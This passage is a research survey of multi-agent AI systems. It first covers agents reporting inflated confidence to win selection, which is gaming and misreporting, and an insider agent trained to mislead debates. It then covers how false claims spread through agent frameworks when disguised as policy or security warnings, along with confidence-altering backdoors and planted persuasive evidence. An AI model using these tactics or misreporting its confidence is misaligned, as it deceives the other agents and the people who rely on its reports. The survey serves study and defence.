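### When discussion helps

Discussion also corrected many errors. In Pitre and colleagues' experiments, the first majority was wrong in 61% of discussions, and about a third of those discussions ended with the right answer. When the first majority was right, only 9% of discussions ended with a wrong answer. The final answer was right 11 to 20 percentage points more often than the first majority on the finance, general-knowledge and fact-combining questions, but 9 points less often on ethical judgements. Some of the gains may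 have causes other than discussion, since agents in some groups could use a calculator or look things up, and some agents had given no answer in the first round.

Huang and colleagues compared the same agents on the same questions with and without a two-round debate. Debate made the average agent more accurate on all five question sets. Readers can calculate the share of agents that were right before the debate from the other figures in the table.

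| Questions | Agents right before debate | Right agents that became wrong | Wrong agents that became right | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 81% | 6% | 55% | +5.9 points |
| Trivia | 71% | 5% | 40% | +7.4 points |
| Mixed reasoning | 59% | 15% | 29% | +2.8 points |
| Expert knowledge | 41% | 19% | 20% | +4.2 points |
| Common misconceptions | 22% | 26% | 11% | +3.2 points |

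Debate corrected wrong agents more often when more agents were right beforehand. This would be expected if agents mostly move towards the common view, whether or not it is right. On questions about misconceptions, a right agent was more than twice as likely to become wrong as a wrong agent was to become right. Average accuracy on these questions still rose because so many agents were wrong to begin with. In a chain, which put more pressure on later agents, it rose by only 0.6 points.

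The average agent can become more accurate without improving the group's answer. When a wrong agent joins a correct majority, the majority's share of the vote grows, but the same answer wins. Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of the winning answer changed relatively little between layouts, even though individual agents often switched answers.

Access to evidence made a much larger difference than adding agents. When Pitre and colleagues let agents retrieve documents for questions that required combining facts, the share of wrong final answers fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the group from three agents to seven produced no significant reduction. This fits with the agents' errors being correlated, because a document can contain facts that none of them knew, while another agent with similar training often repeats what the others already believe.

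The way agents reach agreement also seems to matter. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed discussions. But a language model reviewing the transcripts labelled 71% of failed discussions and 20% of successful ones as containing agreement without proper checking. The model had different instructions for the two groups, which may exaggerate the difference.

Agreement was a better sign of a correct answer when it came before any discussion. Discussions that ended after one round, because the agents' separate answers already matched, reached the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer ones. Many of the questions settled at once were probably easier, so this doesn't show that the longer discussions did harm. But a reader who knows only that the agents agreed can't tell whether they did so before or after discussion. A system could record this by passing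 on each agent's first answer with the final one.

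## Whether errors grow or shrink as AI agents reuse one another's work

Agents in a debate all answer the same question, so each can compare its answer with the others'. In many other multi-agent systems, the agents have different jobs and build on earlier agents' work. A planning agent names a data source, a coding agent writes a program that loads it, and a reviewing agent checks the program. If the source is out of date, the coding agent has no answer of its own to compare with the planning agent's, and the reviewing agent may look only for faults in the code.

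Experiments on such systems seem to contradict each other. In one, a single false claim reached every agent in five of six systems. In another, an error score fell by about a third as a text passed through three agents. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the errors were introduced and what the researchers measured.

### One false claim in six systems

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed a false claim through six software frameworks for building multi-agent systems. LangChain and MetaGPT arrange agents in a chain. LangGraph and CrewAI use a star, in which a central agent, the hub, exchanges messages with all the others. In AutoGen and CAMEL, every agent reads what all the others write. Each system had three or four agents, including a reviewer.

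The researchers put the claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's standing instructions. They counted an agent as having adopted the notice if its output repeated or relied on the notice without rejecting it. In five frameworks every agent adopted the notice, and in LangChain 89% did on average.

These agents had little reason to doubt the notice. An agent's standing instructions come from whoever runs the system, and developers train models to give them great weight. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message instead, it seldom reached the final result, except in MetaGPT's maths tasks, where it did in 47% of runs. When they presented such a claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it reached the final result in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks, and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph both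 use a star layout, so the layout alone doesn't determine how far a claim spreads.

### A contagion model

Xie and colleagues describe this spread with a model like those used for diseases. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ holds the claim in round $t$. Each agent that holds it has one chance per round to pass it to each agent that reads its messages, and succeeds with probability β, the spread rate. An agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ per round, the recovery rate. Then

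$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j\in N(i)}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of agents that $i$ reads. The product is the probability that none of them passes the claim on.

Take five agents that all read one another, with the values that Xie and colleagues fitted to this layout, β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. One agent starts with the claim. In the next round it still holds the claim with probability 0.975, and each of the other four has adopted it with probability 0.37. The expected number of holders rises from 1 to

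0.975 + 4 × 0.37 ≈ 2.46.

That is 49% of the agents. The equation gives 78% after two rounds and 92% after three. Growth slows because fewer agents are left to convince.

Whether a claim starts to spread depends on the early rounds, when almost no agents hold it. The network affects this through one number, its spectral radius ρ. Suppose each agent holds some slips of paper. In every round, it gives a copy of each slip to every agent that reads its work, then discards the original. Over many rounds, the total number of slips grows by an average factor of about ρ per round. With five fully connected agents, every slip becomes four, so ρ is 4. In a star with a hub and four workers, each slip at the hub becomes four, one per worker, and each worker's slip becomes one at the hub. The total therefore quadruples every two rounds, so ρ is 2.

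While the claim is rare, the expected number of holders grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ per round. It rises if

$$\beta\rho > \delta$$

For the five connected agents, the spread rate β is 0.37 and ρ is 4, so βρ is 1.48, about 60 times the recovery rate δ of 0.025. Better recovery alone could not stop the claim, because δ would have to exceed 1.48 and a probability cannot exceed 1. If δ stayed at 0.025, β would have to fall below 0.025/4, which means fewer than 1 in 160 messages could convince their reader.

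To estimate the rates, the researchers gave one of five agents a random codeword and tracked its spread for five rounds. They ran 20 trials per layout. The spectral radii in the table follow from the layouts.

| Layout | Spread rate β | Recovery rate δ | Spectral radius ρ | βρ | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Fully connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
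| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some return links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 1 to 1.7 | 0.85 to 1.47 | 82% |

A random codeword is neither true nor false, so an agent has no grounds for dropping it, and these rates measure copying. The model also fits real attacks less closely, with a typical error of about 17 percentage points on the logs of the disguised and plain insertions.

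### Where the threshold fails

In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the one before it. Messages move towards the end and stop there because nobody reads the last agent, so the spectral radius ρ is zero for a chain of any length. The codeword reached 92% of the agents, although by the threshold it should have faded (βρ = 0 is less than δ = 0.005).

The full equation fits the chain well, with a typical error of about 3 points, so the problem is the shortcut. The spectral radius describes growth that continues because copies keep circulating. In a chain, no copy returns to an earlier agent, so growth must eventually stop, but the claim can reach every agent before then. At a spread rate of 0.92, the claim passes all four handovers on the first attempt about 72% of the time (0.92⁴), and later rounds give it more chances. At a recovery rate of 0.5% per round, it would take about 140 rounds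 for half the agents holding the claim to drop it. Agents that work only once have no later round in which to recover.

For the chain with return links, the prediction fails in the opposite direction. Xie and colleagues gave each pair of neighbours a 30% chance of a link that let the earlier agent read the later one's output. A single such link raises the spectral radius from 0 to 1, which changes the prediction from fading to growth. Yet the codeword reached fewer agents than in the plain chain.

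Xie and colleagues don't discuss the fact that their risk ratio, βρ/δ, is zero for a one-way chain. They do call the ratio "a theoretical heuristic" and say it is not a calibrated predictor of risk. That caution is needed, because a developer who approved every system below the threshold would approve every one-way chain, however readily its agents accept false claims. Many pipelines for drafting, editing and publishing are one-way. For these, it is more useful to estimate the probability that a false claim survives each handover and multiply those probabilities along the chain.

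### Ordinary errors in a chain of three

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, measured the errors that models make without anyone planting them. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. An automated procedure split each answer into single claims and scored the answer from 0 to 1 for hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. The average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains.

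The score may have fallen by the last position because LLaMA-3-70B had earlier answers to correct, or because it hallucinates less than the other models. The models evidently always worked in the same order, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, since the published averages for each model match those for each position to the last decimal.

Jamshidi and colleagues also varied the order of the models, which helps to separate the effect of revising other models' answers from the effect of changing models. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it came first. When it came last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, depending on the order of the other two. The same model thus scored almost 0.09 lower on average when it revised other models' answers, somewhat more than half of the fall in the main experiment. The rest seems to come from the change of model.

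Accuracy, the agreement between the claims and a set of reference facts, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three agents. Both results can hold if later agents make answers safer but less informative. For example, one agent might write that the Western Roman Empire ended in 476, and the next might change this to "the late fifth century". The new version is harder to fault, but it no longer gives the year. When the researchers traced individual claims from one agent to the next, they found that the claim was corrected in 35% of cases and became less wrong in 19%. In another 11% the claim disappeared, and in 4% an agent spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim.

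The chain was slightly less accurate than a single agent, which scored 0.792. An agent that could look up documents was more accurate than both, scoring 0.798 in one of the paper's comparisons and 0.815 in another.

The scoring could also miss errors. Part of it measures how similar a claim is to a reference fact, and "DNA has three strands" is very similar to "DNA has two strands". Another part uses a language model as judge, which may make the same factual errors as the writers. Jamshidi and colleagues adjusted the procedure using annotated examples, but they don't report how often its results match human readers' judgments. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from changes in wording that raise the score without making the claims more accurate.

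### Why a planted claim can spread while ordinary errors fade

An AI model revising an answer about photosynthesis can recognise some of the errors because it learned about the subject in training. But when it reads a claim about where a company keeps its data, it usually has nothing to compare the claim with. In the contagion model, a claim that contradicts an agent's own knowledge would have a lower spread rate and a higher recovery rate than one the agent can't judge.

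The two groups also measured different things. Xie and colleagues counted the agents that repeated one particular claim, while Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the claims in an answer. An average can fall even if some false claims survive unchanged. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, about 34% of the claims they traced from the first agent to the second were errors that stayed the same or got worse, as were 24% of those from the second to the third. If survival at one handover doesn't affect survival at the next, roughly 8% of errors would pass through both without becoming less serious. The true share is probably higher, since a model is more likely to miss an error that another model has missed. A reader might also trust these errors more than the ones that vanished, because three agents appear to have accepted them.

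The best test would be to plant known errors in the same chains and vary how easily the agents could recognise them. Jamshidi and colleagues describe runs with planted errors and runs with longer chains of five and seven agents, but report no results from either.

### Predicting a system from its agents

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed REPA, a method that works for both chains and loops. They ran each question twice, once with a planted error and once without. A language model then scored how much the error had changed each agent's input and output, separately for four kinds of error, including false facts and hallucinations. From these scores, they estimated how strongly each agent responds to errors in what it reads, then combined these estimates along every path to the final answer.

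A simplified example with one kind of error shows the calculation. Three agents work in a row and pass on 90%, 80% and 50% of any change in their input. An error of size 1 at the start changes the final answer by 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. If the third agent also reads the first one's output directly, there is another path, which adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The total is then 0.81, more than twice as much. In general, the effect on all the agents is

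$$(I + W + W^2 + \dots + W^L)\,e$$

where $e$ is the error's direct effect on the agents that receive it, $W$ holds each agent's response to each agent it reads, and $L$ is the number of links in the longest path. Yu and colleagues handle loops by treating each round as a new set of agents. The sum is always finite, and it gives a sensible answer for the one-way chain that defeats the spectral threshold.

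On new questions, the method ranked test conditions by how strongly their final answers would respond to a planted error. The correlation between the predicted and observed rankings averaged 0.84 across three Qwen models, where 1 is a perfect match. A simpler regression, which predicted the final answer directly from the planted error, reached 0.47. The method was only slightly better than the regression at predicting the size of the response, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26.

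Yu and colleagues also point out that they predict how the system responds to an error, not how likely it is to fail. These differ because a final answer can change a lot and still be right, while a change to one number can make it wrong. The measurements also depend on the AI judge. Its scores agreed well with those of two stronger models on factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect) but only moderately on hallucinations (0.60). That comparison involved no people and tested a newer scoring procedure than the one used for the predictions.

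### Hubs, shared inputs and loops

A hub can limit the spread of errors or increase it, depending on where they start. When Xie and colleagues gave a false claim to the hub in LangGraph, it infected the whole system every time, but when they gave one to a worker, the infection rate was 9.7%. In CrewAI the figures were 100% and 15.9%. A worker's error has to get past the hub before the other workers see it, while the hub's own errors reach them directly.

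*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that a central agent can filter errors. The study tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and layouts, with the same tools, instructions and computing budget for each layout. Agents that worked separately and then pooled their results amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a central agent validated the others' work.

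Kim and colleagues describe these factors as "trace-level", meaning that they concern errors in the record of the agents' work, so they don't mean that the systems gave 17 or 4 times as many wrong answers. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives an upper limit on failures when separate agents each do one part of a task and a mistake in any part ruins the whole. With *n* agents, the task can fail at most *n* times as often as one agent does, so a factor of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents. It would also be impossible if a single agent failed more than 6% of the time, because the system would then have to fail more than 100% of the time. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents stopped helping once a single agent exceeded 45% accuracy, so their single agents must often have failed far more than 6% of the time.

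If validation explains the whole difference between the two factors, their ratio means that the central agent stopped about 74% of the errors that would otherwise have gone through. But fewer errors in the record did not always mean better results. Compared with a single agent, teams with a central agent did 81% better on financial analysis, while every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse on a planning task.

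An error does more damage when all the agents read it, because agents that have read the same false document can't correct one another. Yu and colleagues gave false information either to one agent or to every agent that used the shared input. Averaged over six layouts, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when one agent received it and by 16 to 27 points when all did.

The evidence on loops is mixed. In a fully connected group, one of Yu and colleagues' models fell from 38% accuracy to 8% when all agents received the false information. In a layout with rounds of feedback, the same model fell only from 34% to 28%. A loop can carry corrections back upstream as well as errors, but without new evidence the agents will mostly repeat what they already believe. Xie and colleagues argue that errors also become harder to reverse with time. They found that correcting an error at the second,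 fourth or sixth step left 1.0, 2.9 or 3.9 rounds of contaminated work, respectively. However, this measure includes work done before the correction, so it would rise even if late corrections always succeeded. Late corrections leave more work to redo, but this result doesn't show that agents resist them.

### Checking claims at each handover

Xie and colleagues also built a remedy, a software layer between the agents that records each claim's origin. It splits every message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from these and returns contradictory ones to the sender for rewriting. In the least strict mode, it labels all other claims as uncertain and passes them on. In the middle mode, it checks uncertain claims from influential agents, such as those that summarise or decide, and in the strictest mode it checks them all.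 For these checks it uses a language model and a knowledge base that the researchers built.

The table gives averages over three frameworks and three ways of inserting a false claim. Tokens are the words and parts of words that the models read and write.

| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result | Time per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
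| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 seconds |
| Record of origin, cheapest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 seconds |
| Record of origin, middle mode | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 seconds |
| Record of origin, strictest mode | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 seconds |

The middle mode did nearly as well as the strictest while using about half as many tokens, which suggests that checks are most useful on influential agents. The layer barely helped when it could detect false claims but not block them. Only 3% of results were then free of the claim, compared with 2% with no defence.

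The 89% figure somewhat overstates how well the defence works, because a third of the attacks were plain insertions, which mostly fail without any defence. Against the disguised claims alone, the mode that checks least stopped an average of 86%, and the strictest stopped 93%. The lowest result was 58%, for LangGraph in the mode that checks least, against claims presented as company policy. Against fake security warnings in LangGraph, all three modes stopped 77%, so extra checking made no difference there.

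The layer also needs correct answers to check claims against. If it confirmed a false claim, it would block true claims that contradicted it. The attackers in these tests did not adapt to the defence. Every run also contained an attack, so the results don't show how often the layer would delay correct claims in ordinary work. In AutoGen, the layer cut the share of agents reached from 76% to 17% in its lightest mode and 8% in its strictest, but it did not bring βρ below δ. The fitted rates still imply slow growth, which might matter in longer runs.

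Outside evidence also helps with errors that nobody planted. Yu and colleagues used their estimates to choose one agent in each system and gave it retrieved documents. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on average, and token use rose by 16%. Giving documents to every agent used many more tokens and was clearly better for only one of the three models.

On this evidence, how a claim enters a system affects its spread at least as much as the layout does. In five of the six frameworks, a false claim rarely succeeded until it was presented as policy or as a security warning, and then it succeeded in most runs. The codeword reached at least 82% of agents whatever the layout. Errors are most likely to grow when a false claim looks like an instruction and the agents can't judge it from their own knowledge, especially if it enters at a hub or through a document they all read. Errors tend to shrink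 when later agents know the subject or can consult independent evidence, provided they can stop a bad claim, not just comment on it.

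## Attacks that create false confidence

Attackers can make a false claim seem authoritative by presenting it as policy or as a security warning. They can also change the confidence figure a model reports, or train an agent to argue persuasively for a wrong answer. Agents that compete for attention may overstate their confidence even without an attacker.

### Changing the confidence a model reports

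A calibration attack changes a model's confidence without changing its answer. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested four kinds on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. The attacker shifts the program's confidence by adding a little noise to a picture. An underconfidence attack lowers confidence and an overconfidence attack raises it. A random attack moves each confidence score to an arbitrary level, which is less conspicuous because few of the scores end up extreme. The maximum miscalibration attack gives right answers low confidence and wrong answers high confidence. Monitoring accuracy alone will not reveal any of these attacks, because the answers stay the same.

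The worst case is easy to calculate. Suppose a classifier chooses among $K$ categories and is right a fraction $q$ of the time. It must give its chosen category a probability of at least $1/K$, or another category would overtake it. If its right answers all have confidence $1/K$ and its wrong ones all have 100%, the expected calibration error is

$$q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1 - q) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

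With 90% accuracy and 100 categories, that is 99.1 points out of a possible 100.

But the calibration error is a poor measure of the harm. If an overconfidence attack pushes every answer of this classifier to 100%, the error is only 10 points, because 90% of the answers are right. If an underconfidence attack could push every answer down to 1%, the error would be 89 points. The overconfidence attack may still do more harm to an organisation that sends only doubtful cases to a person, because no case would look doubtful. One of the defences that Obadinma and colleagues propose raises low confidence scores, on the assumption that attacks do most of their damage by lowering them. This suits the aim of reducing the calibration error but does nothing to stop false confidence. They also tested a wide range of existing defences and found that these had serious limitations.

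### When doubtful cases no longer look doubtful

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system decides 1,000 insurance claims and gets 100 wrong. Decisions with at least 90% confidence take effect automatically. A reviewer checks the rest and catches 90% of the errors. On a normal day, 800 decisions pass the threshold, 20 of them wrong. The reviewer gets the other 200, of which 80 are wrong, and misses 8. In total, 28 errors get through.

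An attacker then raises the confidence of 60 of those 80 wrong decisions above the threshold. The system's answers and accuracy stay the same, but 860 decisions now pass automatically, 80 of them wrong. The reviewer gets the other 140, which include 20 errors, and misses 2. The number of uncaught errors rises from 28 to 82. The reviewer might conclude that the system has improved, because only 14% of the cases she sees are wrong, down from 40%.

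*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) measured how well such thresholds work when an attack does change the answers. The programs tested sorted small photographs into categories and had gone through adversarial training, in which developers include attacked pictures in the training data so that the program learns to classify them correctly. Some attacks still succeeded, and many of the resulting errors came with high confidence, which made them hard for a threshold to catch. With the risk of error held at 5%, programs trained by three strong methods could accept only 26%, 23% and 18% of the attacked pictures, and a person would have to check the rest.

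Sournac and colleagues also argue that training can make a program harder to fool while making its confidence a worse guide to its mistakes. Their main measure is the share of pictures that a program gets wrong but accepts, averaged over all possible confidence thresholds for acceptance. In one comparison, a program trained with a method called TRADES classified 52.9% of attacked pictures correctly, against 51.6% with standard adversarial training, but its average share of accepted mistakes was also higher, at 12.8% against 12.3%.

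Another of their examples is weaker than it looks because its figures average attacked pictures with ordinary ones. On that average, a method called IKL-AT was more accurate than standard adversarial training but had a slightly higher share of accepted errors (8.00% against 7.85%). On attacked pictures alone, IKL-AT had the lower share in all four training set-ups, so its disadvantage came entirely from ordinary pictures. A buyer can't assume that a program trained to resist attacks also reports trustworthy confidence, but these results don't establish that resistance usually makes confidence under attack worse. When Sournac and colleagues trained programs to keep both their answers and their confidence stable under attack, average accuracy rose to 71.8%, from 70.3% for the best earlier method, and the share of accepted errors fell from 7.7% to 6.5%.

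### Artificial doubt

An attacker can also do damage by making a reliable system look unsure. In the insurance example, suppose he leaves the wrong decisions alone and lowers the confidence of 600 right ones below the threshold. The reviewer then receives 800 cases, still with 80 errors, but has time for only 200. If she picks these at random, she will see about 20 errors and catch 18. If the cases she can't reach take effect unchecked, 62 errors from her pile get through along with the 20 that passed the threshold, for a total of 82, the same as when the attacker created false confidence.

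The best-known attacks on language models' confidence lower it rather than raise it. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters a backdoor, which is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. They trained the models further on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of them with the signal. The models learned to spread their probability almost evenly over the options when the signal was present, while keeping the same option on top, and to behave normally when it was absent.

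With the simplest signal, the attack succeeded on every test question for three of the models and on 97.2% for the fourth. Zeng and colleagues counted any rise in uncertainty as a success, so these rates measure how reliably the attack raised uncertainty, not by how much. The attack also carried over to medical exam questions, though its success rate for one model was only 57.2%. The experiments only tested making models doubtful, but the same method could presumably make a model certain, since the attacker chooses which probabilities to train towards.

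Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested attacks on the confidence that models state in words. Their programs searched for small changes to a prompt, such as synonyms and typing errors, that made the model report lower confidence. The largest reduction in average confidence was 30%, but most were much smaller. Two of the search methods lowered confidence by averages of 5.8 and 7.6 points over 24 combinations of model, question set and way of asking.

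More alarmingly, the model often switched to a different answer as a side effect, without sounding any less sure. In one test on Llama-3-8B, small random changes to the words altered 57% of the answers that had been right and 69% of those that had been wrong. Average confidence fell only from 87.1% to 83.1%, and it fell at all on just 19% of the questions. A reader downstream would have seen a confident answer either way, and could not have told from the stated confidence that a typing error could overturn it. Obadinma and Zhu found that most common defences did little or made matters worse.

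### Persuading the receiver

An attacker who can't alter a model's scores may still be able to send it a confident message. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had a language model choose between two answers to the same question and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. One answer explained the truth in a neutral tone, while the other argued forcefully for a common falsehood without admitting any doubt. The researchers ran the test with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and each model wrote both answers and judged them.

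They wanted a measure that treats a confident mistake as worse than a hesitant one. If $c_i$ is the judge's confidence on question $i$, their confidence-weighted override rate is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{misled}} c_i}{\sum_{i} c_i}$$

where the top sum includes only the questions on which the judge chose the falsehood. For $c_i$ they multiply the judge's own rating, rescaled so that 5 becomes 1, by the probability that the model computes internally for its choice. A rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

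Suppose a judge gets one question in four wrong. If its confidence is 0.9 on that question and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 on the others, its confidence-weighted error rate is 0.9/2.0, or 45%. If its confidence is 0.2 on the wrong answer and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 on the right ones, the weighted rate is 10%. Comparing the weighted rate with the plain 25% shows whether the judge is more confident when it is misled. The weighted rate alone can't show this, because many hesitant errors can produce the same figure as a few confident ones.

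Judges of every size sometimes chose the falsehood with high confidence. Most made the fewest confident errors when both answers were limited to about 90 to 120 words. Most were more easily misled on ordinary questions than on questions designed to be tricky. The judges usually reported lower confidence when they were wrong, but Phi-4, one of the largest models, still reported fairly high confidence.

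Agarwal and Khanna attribute the errors to rhetoric, but their design doesn't fully support that conclusion. The forceful side always argued for the falsehood, and the falsehoods were common misconceptions that a model may have learned in training. If both sides had also been tested writing in the same neutral tone, the results would have shown how many errors came from the claims and how many from the style.

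### A fact-checker with one source

The judge in that experiment saw both the truth and the falsehood, but the fact-checking language models in *Debate to Deceive* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) saw only one passage of evidence, which the attacker had written. To produce it, the attacker had two AI agents debate the claim, one defending the true verdict and the other the false one, and put the arguments for the false verdict into the passage. The attack made true claims look false and false claims look true.

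Attacks produced the verdict the attacker wanted 98.8% of the time against Qwen3-32B and 88% to 100% of the time against four smaller models, depending on the model. A defence meant to detect planted instructions blocked none of 800 attacks on Qwen3-32B, as expected, since the passages contained arguments rather than instructions. In 11 of 1,600 attempts, the attack failed because the model writing the passage refused to argue for an obvious health falsehood.

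Some of those verdicts would have been wrong without any attack. When the researchers gave the model the claim alone, it returned the attacker's verdict in an estimated 23.5% of cases. The attack succeeded in 99.0% of the remaining cases, so prior mistakes don't explain the result.

The design probably explains much of the attacks' success. A fact-checker that must judge a claim by the evidence it receives has little reason to decide against the only side presented, especially when that evidence is a single coherent passage. Rhetorical skill seems to have made little difference. When the debating agents picked their style of argument at random instead of learning which worked best, 95.6% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 97.9% for the learned version. A checker that drew on several independent sources would be harder to fool, but these experiments don't show how much harder. They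 also recorded only the model's verdict, not its confidence in that verdict.

### An insider in the debate

*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker that takes part in the discussion. Three honest agents and one insider debated 400 multiple-choice questions, three times each. The insider always argued for a wrong option chosen in advance. It ran on a smaller model than the honest agents, but it had learned to predict their responses from about 3,000 recorded debates and then trained against simulated versions of them. During a real debate, it drafted several messages and sent the one with the largest predicted effect.

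The honest agents answered 68.9% of questions correctly without an insider and 25.4% with a trained one. Most of the drop came from the training, since an untrained insider on the same model only lowered accuracy to 61.0%. The strongest earlier attack lowered it to 42.8%. A group of agents may therefore cope fairly well with a member that merely argues for wrong answers but still fail against one trained on how the others react.

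The insider learned to present derivations that seemed to support the wrong option, to assert that option confidently, and to claim that the group had already agreed on it. An agent that believes this last claim treats a consensus that never existed as evidence. A separate language model that read the transcripts identified the insider in 13.0% of debates. It also accused somebody in 20.5% of debates with no insider, so an accusation from it would be little evidence that an insider was present.

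The insider was less successful in a game in which the honest agents start at random points on a number line and try to meet at the same number within ten rounds. When the insider could message everyone, it cut the share of games in which the honest agents met from 45.8% to 14.0%. It had less effect when it was linked to two agents, and the attack failed when it was linked to only one, either at the end of a line or at the edge of a star. The agent at the centre of that star had instructions to be stubborn, which may account for part of the failure. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that a hub can stop most false claims that come from a single worker. It doesn't show that limiting an insider's contacts would protect a debate, because in the debates every agent read all the others, and the insider had to unite them around a wrong answer rather than keep them apart.

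Ju and colleagues also tested four defences in the debates:

| Defence | Accuracy without an insider | Accuracy with the insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Filtering by confidence | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Filtering by meaning | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Numerical filtering | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial training of the honest agents | 71.3% | 68.8% |

Filtering messages by confidence helped least. That is unsurprising when the attacker has learned to sound sure.

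For the adversarial training, the researchers collected situations in which honest agents faced the insider and sampled several replies to each. They then trained the agents to prefer replies that matched the answer the agents had given when no insider was present. The trained agents also withstood the strongest earlier attack, which was not in their training, with 68.1% accuracy.

This is the best result for any defence in the study, but the training rewards agents for sticking to their original answer whether or not it was right. Average accuracy without an insider didn't fall, though agents could still have become less willing to accept a correct objection from a minority. Ju and colleagues also didn't retrain the insider against the hardened agents, as a determined attacker would.

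### When agents gain by overstating their confidence

Human advisers became more overconfident when they competed for customers. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether competition has the same effect on AI agents. Six agents each produced a contribution to a task and reported how likely it was to be relevant. A coordinator could use only two contributions, and it chose those with the highest reported likelihoods. The researchers fixed the agents' contributions and evidence beforehand, so only the reports could change.

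When the agents learned that selection would benefit them, their reports were 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when they were neutrally asked to report again. Of the eligible agents, 95.8% crossed the cutoff for selection. The agents had given lower figures in their first, neutral reports, so this differs from ordinary miscalibration, and better training in self-assessment wouldn't remove it.

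Rewarding agents partly by a scoring rule that encourages honest reports, such as the Brier score, reduced the average rise to 0.070, but 51.6% of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff.

The arithmetic explains why. Under the Brier score, an agent that overstates its true estimate by $d$ loses $d^2$ on average. If selection is worth $b$ to the agent and the score has weight $\eta$, then overstating pays whenever

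$$b > \eta d^2$$

Suppose an agent's honest estimate is 60%, the cutoff is just under 65%, and $\eta$ is 1. If the agent reports 65%, it takes a penalty of 0.05² = 0.0025 and gains $b$, the value of being selected. If $b$ is 0.1, overstating benefits any agent whose honest estimate is less than about 32 points below the cutoff. A heavier weight on the score narrows this range but never eliminates it, because the penalty shrinks to almost nothing near the cutoff while $b$ stays the same.

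Agents that can do this arithmetic may exaggerate more. When agents had a tool that showed the expected payoff of each possible report, 75.3% crossed the cutoff under the same scoring rule. But Zhou and colleagues told the agents the payoffs, and a deployed agent might never receive such a description. It could still plausibly learn to exaggerate, without anyone intending it, if its developers trained it on a measure that rises whenever a coordinator picks its output.

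### What the attacks require

How much of this could happen outside a laboratory depends first on what an attacker must be able to do.

| Study | What the attacker needs | Systems tested |
|---|---|---|
| Obadinma and colleagues, calibration attacks | To alter the input, and either query the model repeatedly or know its internals | Image classifiers |
| Sournac and colleagues, thresholds | To alter the input precisely | Image classifiers |
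| Zeng and colleagues, backdoor | To retrain the model before others use it | Four language models, 7 to 34 billion parameters |
| Obadinma and Zhu, stated confidence | To alter the question or the instructions, and see the stated confidence | Llama-3 (two sizes), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
| Agarwal and Khanna, judge | To supply one of the two answers | Five open models, 3 to 14 billion parameters |
| Huang and colleagues, fact-checking | To place a passage in the evidence | Five open models, 7 to 32 billion parameters |
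| Ju and colleagues, insider | A seat in the debate, the other agents' instructions, and thousands of recorded and live debates | Mainly Qwen3.5-9B, with other models in the number game |
| Zhou and colleagues, incentives | No attacker, only agents that gain from selection | Qwen3 (two sizes) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro |

The backdoor requires the most control over the model, but many organisations download models that strangers have modified. The insider attack requires information that an outsider would rarely have, though someone who supplies an agent to a shared system could get it more easily by watching the system work for a few weeks. Ju and colleagues found that the debate attack was almost as effective when they reworded the honest agents' instructions, so the attacker doesn't need to know the exact wording.

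An attacker who plants evidence on a web page needs a search tool to find that page and no better evidence. The fact-checking experiments skipped this step by giving the passage directly to the model, so planting evidence may not be the easiest attack, even though anyone can publish a web page.

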